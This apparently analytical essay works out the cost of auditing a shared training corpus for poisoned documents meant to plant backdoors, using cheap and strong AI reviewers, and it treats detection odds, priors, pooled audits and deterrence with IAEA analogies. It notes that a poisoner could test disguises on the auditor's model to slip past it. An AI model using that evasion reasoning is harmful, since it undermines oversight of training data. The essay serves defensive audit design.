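| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $8,900 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.60 | $19,000 | $1.6 million |
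| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $357,000 | $30 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $715,000 | $60 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $893,000 | $75 million |

The cheapest models could read all 10 billion documents for less than a million dollars. If one of them reviewed documents well enough, the consortium would have no reason to sample. Sampling still makes sense for the strong models, which would cost tens of millions of dollars to run on the whole corpus.

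Real bills could be higher. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so a corpus of pages not stripped down to their main text would cost around two and a half times as much to read. The auditor's instructions also count as input each time, although repeated text costs between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal price, depending on the model. Both companies charge 10% more on their newer models to process text in a particular region, which some states would probably require.

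### Paying for false alarms

Somebody also has to deal with the clean documents that the reader wrongly flags. Suppose the model flags one clean document in a thousand. A strong model then rereads each flagged document, writes about 3,000 tokens of analysis and wrongly keeps one clean document in a hundred. A person spends an hour on each document that remains. For every million documents in the sample, the costs are:

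| Step | Cheap first reader (Haiku 5.5) | Strong first reader (Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Read every document | $75 | $3,000 |
| Reread the 1,000 flagged documents | $32 | $32 |
| Investigate the 10 that remain | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $407 | $3,332 |

For 119 million documents, this costs about $48,000 if the cheap model reads first and $400,000 if the strong model does. With the cheap model, about three quarters of the cost is for the ten hours of human work.

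The total cost therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In the test by Lamerton and Roger, a small model gave its top warning to about 2% of clean conversations. At that rate, the cheap plan would cost about $6,700 per million documents, or $800,000 for the sample, with 99% of the money spent on checking flags. The auditor could set a stricter threshold for flagging, but the reader would miss more of the poison.

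The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a "nested" plan for nuclear inspections, which divides the sample among two or three measurement methods and uses the most precise one as little as possible. The cheaper methods can detect that most of an item's material is missing, but detecting a small shortage requires a precise measurement. A consortium could similarly use a cheap model to scan many documents for crude poison and a strong model to check a smaller random sample for subtler kinds. The strong model's sample has to include documents that the cheap model passed, because any poison the cheap model missed will be in those documents.

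### From a budget to a detection probability

The next table shows the chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents for each budget. Review costs $1.50 a document for people, $400 per million documents for the cheap model and $3,300 per million for the strong one. The three columns assume different levels of recognition across the whole process, including the checks on flagged documents. In the first two, the reviewer independently recognises 90% or 10% of the poisoned documents. In the last, all the poisoned documents share one disguise, which the reviewer has a 50% chance of seeing through.

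| Budget | Reader | Documents read | 90% recognised | 10% recognised | Shared disguise, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | People | 6,700 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| | Cheap model | 25 million | 43% | 6% | 23% |
| | Strong model | 3 million | 7% | 0.8% | 4% |
| $100,000 | People | 67,000 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| | Cheap model | 250 million | 99.7% | 47% | 50% |
| | Strong model | 30 million | 49% | 7% | 27% |
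| $1 million | People | 670,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| | Cheap model | 2.5 billion | almost 100% | 99.8% | 50% |
| | Strong model | 300 million | 99.9% | 53% | 50% |
| $10 million | People | 6.7 million | 14% | 1.7% | 8% |
| | Cheap model | all 10 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| | Strong model | 3 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| $100 million | People | 67 million | 78% | 15% | 41% |

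Risk-weighted sampling could stretch any of these budgets, if the auditor has good evidence about where the poison is.

### Is recognition really what limits the audit?

The confidence a member can buy depends on who reads the sample. With human reviewers, sample size is the limit at any budget a consortium is likely to approve. In the table, even $10 million of careful human reading gives at most a 14% chance of success.

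If the poisoned documents share a disguise, a model reviewer's ability to recognize it starts to matter more than sample size at a surprisingly small budget. Suppose the cheap model has a 50% chance of recognizing the disguise and the auditor has $10,000. Doubling the budget would raise the detection probability from 23% to 36%, and improving the model's chance from 50% to 75% would raise it to 35%, about the same gain. With $100,000, doubling the budget would add only about a tenth of a percentage point, while the same improvement in the model would add 25 points. For the strong model, the two changes help about equally at a budget of about $100,000.

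If the reviewer misses documents independently, extra spending keeps improving the chance of detection for longer. A cheap model that recognises only 10% of the poisoned documents has a 47% chance of finding at least one for $100,000 and a 99.8% chance for $1 million. On a small budget, the best reviewer is the one that recognises the most poisoned documents per dollar. The strong model costs about eight times as much per document, so it is the better choice only if it recognises more than eight times as large a share of the poisoned documents it reads. On a large budget, the cheap model can read everything, and the auditor can afford to choose the reviewer that recognises poisoned documents under the most kinds of disguise.

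The column for 10% recognition probably overstates how well weak reviewers perform, because it assumes they have the same false-alarm rate as good ones. A model that recognises little poison may also flag more clean text, which would use up the budget much sooner.

So the claim is right for model reviewers facing a careful poisoner, who has good reason to use one well-tested disguise. A member with $1 million should spend only part of it on reading. The rest would do more good if spent on writing realistic poisoned documents and measuring which reviewers catch them.

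### What a clean sample rules out

If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents of a kind the reviewer recognises, an audit of 119 million documents would probably find at least one. Finding none does not mean that the corpus has a 95% chance of being clean.

A smaller sample can still rule out larger numbers of poisoned documents. The chance of a clean sample is (1 − f)^K, and setting it to 5% gives the largest K that a clean sample leaves plausible. For a small sample, this is roughly 3N/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table assumes a corpus of 10 billion documents and a reviewer who recognises every poisoned one.

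| Clean sample | Rules out, at 95% confidence | Cost with people | Cost with the cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 30 million | $1,500 | under $1 |
| 100,000 | more than 300,000 | $150,000 | $40 |
| 1 million | more than 30,000 | $1.5 million | $400 |
| 10 million | more than 3,000 | $15 million | $4,000 |
| 119 million | about 250 or more | $179 million | $48,000 |
| 1 billion | more than 28 | $1.5 billion | $400,000 |

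If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a sample of a million documents will come up clean about 97.5% of the time. A clean sample of that size does rule out 30,000 poisoned documents, but that is 120 times as many as the attack needs. If the reviewer independently misses half of the poisoned documents, the numbers in the second column roughly double.

### How far a clean sample should lower suspicion

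A member mostly wants to know how likely it is that the corpus is poisoned, now that the audit has found nothing. Bayes' rule gives the answer, but it needs a starting point, called the prior. This is the probability the member would have given to poisoning before the audit. If the prior is π and the audit detects poison with probability P, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − P) / [π(1 − P) + (1 − π)]

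If 100 of 1,000 consortia like this one have a poisoned corpus, the prior is 10%. An audit with a 95% detection probability catches 95 of the 100 and misses five. The 900 consortia with unpoisoned corpora also pass, assuming the auditors clear up every false alarm. So five of the 905 clean results, or about 0.6%, come from poisoned corpora.

If the reviewer can see through only 30% of the disguises a poisoner might use, the detection probability falls to 0.3 × 95%, or 28.5%. About 72 of the 100 poisoned corpora then pass, along with the 900 clean ones, so a clean result lowers the chance of poisoning only from 10% to 7.4%.

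| Audit that came up clean | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million documents, every disguise recognised | 0.98% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 119 million, every disguise recognised | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 119 million, half of disguises recognised | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 119 million, 30% of disguises recognised | 0.7% | 7.4% | 42% |
| Whole corpus, 30% of disguises recognised | 0.7% | 7.2% | 41% |

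Having the same reviewer read the other 9.88 billion documents lowers the 7.4% only to 7.2%, because 70 of the 72 poisoned corpora that passed used a disguise that the reviewer cannot recognise.

The 30% figure applies to a poisoner that picked its disguise blindly. A poisoner that tested its drafts on the same model would choose from the 70% that escape detection. Against that poisoner, the detection probability is close to zero, and the member should be about as suspicious after a clean audit as before.

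The prior is the weakest part of the calculation, since no record exists of how often states poison shared training data. Members will disagree about it, and will still disagree after a clean audit. With a perfect reviewer, a member that put the chance of poisoning at 1% before the audit would put it at 0.05% afterward, while one that started at 50% would end at 4.8%. To get below 1%, the more suspicious member needs a detection probability of 99%, which requires sampling 183 million documents. Reading the extra documents with the cheap model would cost about $26,000, so a consortium could plan the audit around its most suspicious member.

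Other evidence can lower the prior before the auditor reads anything. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only after evaluating its samples along with all the other relevant information it has, including any signs of undeclared activities. For a training corpus, records showing where each contributor's text came from would provide similar evidence.

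### Pooling several audits

Members could each audit an independent random sample and share the results. The chance that all of them miss the poison is then the product of their separate chances of missing it. If reviewers recognise every poisoned document they see, two audits that each have a 95% chance of catching the poison will together miss it only 0.25% of the time.

The gain disappears if the members all use the same reviewer and that reviewer cannot detect the disguised poison, because every audit then has the same systematic error. The IAEA distinguishes between random and systematic error when measuring nuclear material. Repeating a measurement reduces random error, which varies each time, but not systematic error, which stays constant.

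The table compares ways for five members to pool their work. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of recognizing a disguised document as poisoned, and in the last column those chances are independent.

| Arrangement | All use the same reviewer | Five different reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each member reads 23.8 million documents (119 million in all) | 47.5% | 72% |
| Each member reads 119 million documents (596 million in all) | 50% | 96% |

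Using different reviewers raises the chance from 47.5% to 72% without anyone reading more documents, which makes it the most efficient improvement available to a consortium. In practice the gain would be smaller, because language models learn from much of the same text and probably miss some of the same poisoned documents. Members could choose models from different companies, and at least one could have people review a small part of its sample.

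One of the five auditors may also be the poisoner. It can report a clean result without reading anything, so the other members can't rely on its share of the work. If the five split the 119 million documents evenly and recognise every poisoned document they read, the four honest auditors still have a 91% chance of finding at least one. If the five use different reviewers and the poisoned documents all share one disguise, losing the poisoner's audit lowers the chance from 72% to 64%.

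Members can check one another's finds more easily than their clean results. A member that finds a poisoned document can show it to everyone, along with the fingerprint that proves it was on the contributor's list, but nobody can show that they read 23.8 million documents carefully. Each member should therefore count only the audits it trusts and treat the rest as extra assurance.

### Whether the risk of being caught deters a state

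An audit can also prevent poisoning, if contributors expect to be caught and mind the consequences. Karamuk and colleagues work out when that is enough, under the assumption that a cheat cares only about average gains and losses. Let G be what it gains if the poison goes unnoticed, R what it loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating brings (1 − p)G − pR on average, so it does not pay when

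p ≥ G/(G + R)

A 10% chance of being caught deters a cheat only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. The minimum penalty is 19 times the gain at a 5% chance, equal to the gain at 50%, and about a twentieth of the gain at 95%. Secret redraws of the sample would weaken the deterrent, since five of them at a 10% detection rate would raise the minimum penalty to almost 100,000 times the gain.

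A 10% chance of finding at least one of 250 recognisable poisoned documents requires a sample of 4.2 million documents, which costs about $1,700 to check with the cheap model. If a state really faced a penalty worth nine times its gain, that chance of detection would deter it at almost no cost.

States probably don't face such a penalty. Karamuk and colleagues take the penalty as given and say that audits like theirs need a credible one. No court can fine a state nine times the value of a backdoor into another state's ministries. The consortium can punish a member through publicity, lost trust and expulsion, but how much these hurt depends on the member. Contributor E supplies 2% of the text and perhaps could not build such a model alone, so expulsion might hurt it badly. If the others expelled A, they would lose half of the corpus and perhaps the whole project, and A knows this.

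A contributor that planted poison may also escape punishment after the auditor finds it, by blaming a stranger who posted the text on a website the contributor crawled. Suppose the other members hold the contributor responsible in a share a of the cases where they find poison. In the rest, it loses the backdoor but faces no penalty. To deter poisoning, the penalty then has to be at least (1 − p)G/(pa). With a 10% chance of detection and a 50% chance of blame, that is 18 times the gain. With a 95% chance of detection and the same chance of blame, it is about a tenth of the gain. If there is no penalty, a contributor loses almost nothing by trying, and poisoning is worthwhile at any detection probability below 100%.

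Since large penalties are unlikely, a consortium would do better to rely on a high chance of detection, which model reviewers make affordable. The reviewer's ability to recognize disguised documents also limits that chance. If it can see through only half of the disguises, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50%, and the penalty must be at least as large as the gain to be a deterrent.

A contributor acts on its own estimate of p, which may differ from the auditor's. If it has tested its documents on the auditor's model, it will believe it is safe, and no sample size will deter it. The auditor can keep some deterrence by not naming its reviewers until contributors have finalized their lists, so that contributors have to guess which reviewers it will use.

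The IAEA counts deterrence among the aims of its inspections but calls it "essentially non-quantifiable". It expects the risk of early detection to deter states, and better detection capabilities to deter them more. Its statute allows its board to act when a state does not comply, but the agency does not try to calculate whether that would leave a cheating state worse off.

### Announcing the plan in advance

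An equal-fraction plan is no less effective when the auditor announces it. In other kinds of inspection, a random plan can even work better announced than secret, because the inspector can then act as what Avenhaus and colleagues call the leader. The inspected party can't take that role, because it can't openly declare that it intends to cheat.

*Recursive Inspection Games* shows this in an extension of Dresher's game, where an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to watch. It credits Michael Maschler's work of the 1960s with introducing the inspector who commits to a plan first. Its formulas can be applied to a small case in which the consortium receives a contributor's text in two instalments and can audit only one. The contributor gains 1 if its poison goes undetected and loses 1 if it is caught, and an audit always finds any poison present.

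The inspector's best plan is to audit the first instalment with probability one third and otherwise save the audit for the second. A contributor that poisons the first instalment gains 1 with probability two thirds and loses 1 with probability one third, for an average gain of one third. A contributor that waits can poison the second instalment safely if the audit has already been used, which happens one time in three. Its average gain is also one third, so it has no reason to poison early.

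If neither side announces anything, the contributor also has to be unpredictable. Suppose poison the audit catches still does the consortium half as much harm as poison it misses. The contributor then poisons the first instalment two times in three, and the consortium's average loss is two thirds of the harm from an undetected backdoor. If the consortium publicly commits to the one-third probability, the contributor delivers a clean first instalment, and the average loss falls to one third. The contributor does so even though it would gain the same by poisoning, because the consortium could make honesty strictly better for it by raising the probability slightly.

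The commitment has to be believable. *Recursive Inspection Games* gives the example of a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can verify. A public random number that nobody controls would work equally well for a consortium.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar conclusion for inspections over time that can produce false alarms. If the inspector announces its procedures beforehand, the other side complies with the rules under reasonable assumptions.

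In the two-instalment case, the contributor cheats as soon as the inspections run out. A consortium can avoid this by waiting until every contributor has delivered all its text and then sampling from the whole collection. No document arrives after the last inspection, so a contributor can't add poison knowing it won't be inspected.

### The detection levels that nuclear inspectors accept

The IAEA commonly uses three verification levels, which it calls random low, medium and high, with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. It calculates how many items to check with the same formula that gives 119 million documents for a 95% chance of detection in the running example. The table applies the agency's levels to the corpus and adds 95% for comparison. The last column gives the smallest penalty that would deter a cheat who cares only about average gains and is certain to be blamed if the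 poison is found.

| Detection probability | Documents to read | People | Cheap model | Strong model | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 8.9 million | $13 million | $3,600 | $30,000 | 4 times the gain |
| 50% (medium) | 27.7 million | $42 million | $11,000 | $92,000 | equal to the gain |
| 90% (high) | 91.7 million | $138 million | $37,000 | $306,000 | a ninth of the gain |
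| 95% | 119 million | $179 million | $48,000 | $400,000 | a nineteenth of the gain |

The agency warns that the detection probability it achieves may be lower than the level it selects, because a measurement may fail to identify a falsified item. Its selected levels are therefore like the detection probabilities for a perfect reviewer. An auditor who quoted 90% without stating how often reviewers recognize a poisoned document would omit the same qualification.

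A consortium should not take the 20% level as a precedent. Nuclear inspectors usually have other protections, such as seals, cameras and dust samples from the site, and they make repeat visits. If stolen material stays missing, five inspections that each have a 50% chance of detecting the theft have a 97% chance together. A training corpus normally gets a single audit, and the consortium starts to rely on the model soon afterwards.

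A consortium can partly copy the repeat visits by keeping the corpus and its list of fingerprints for as long as anyone uses the model. Each new generation of reviewers could then read a fresh sample. A later audit could not undo the training, but it might find a disguise that the first reviewers did not recognise, and the members could then withdraw the model.
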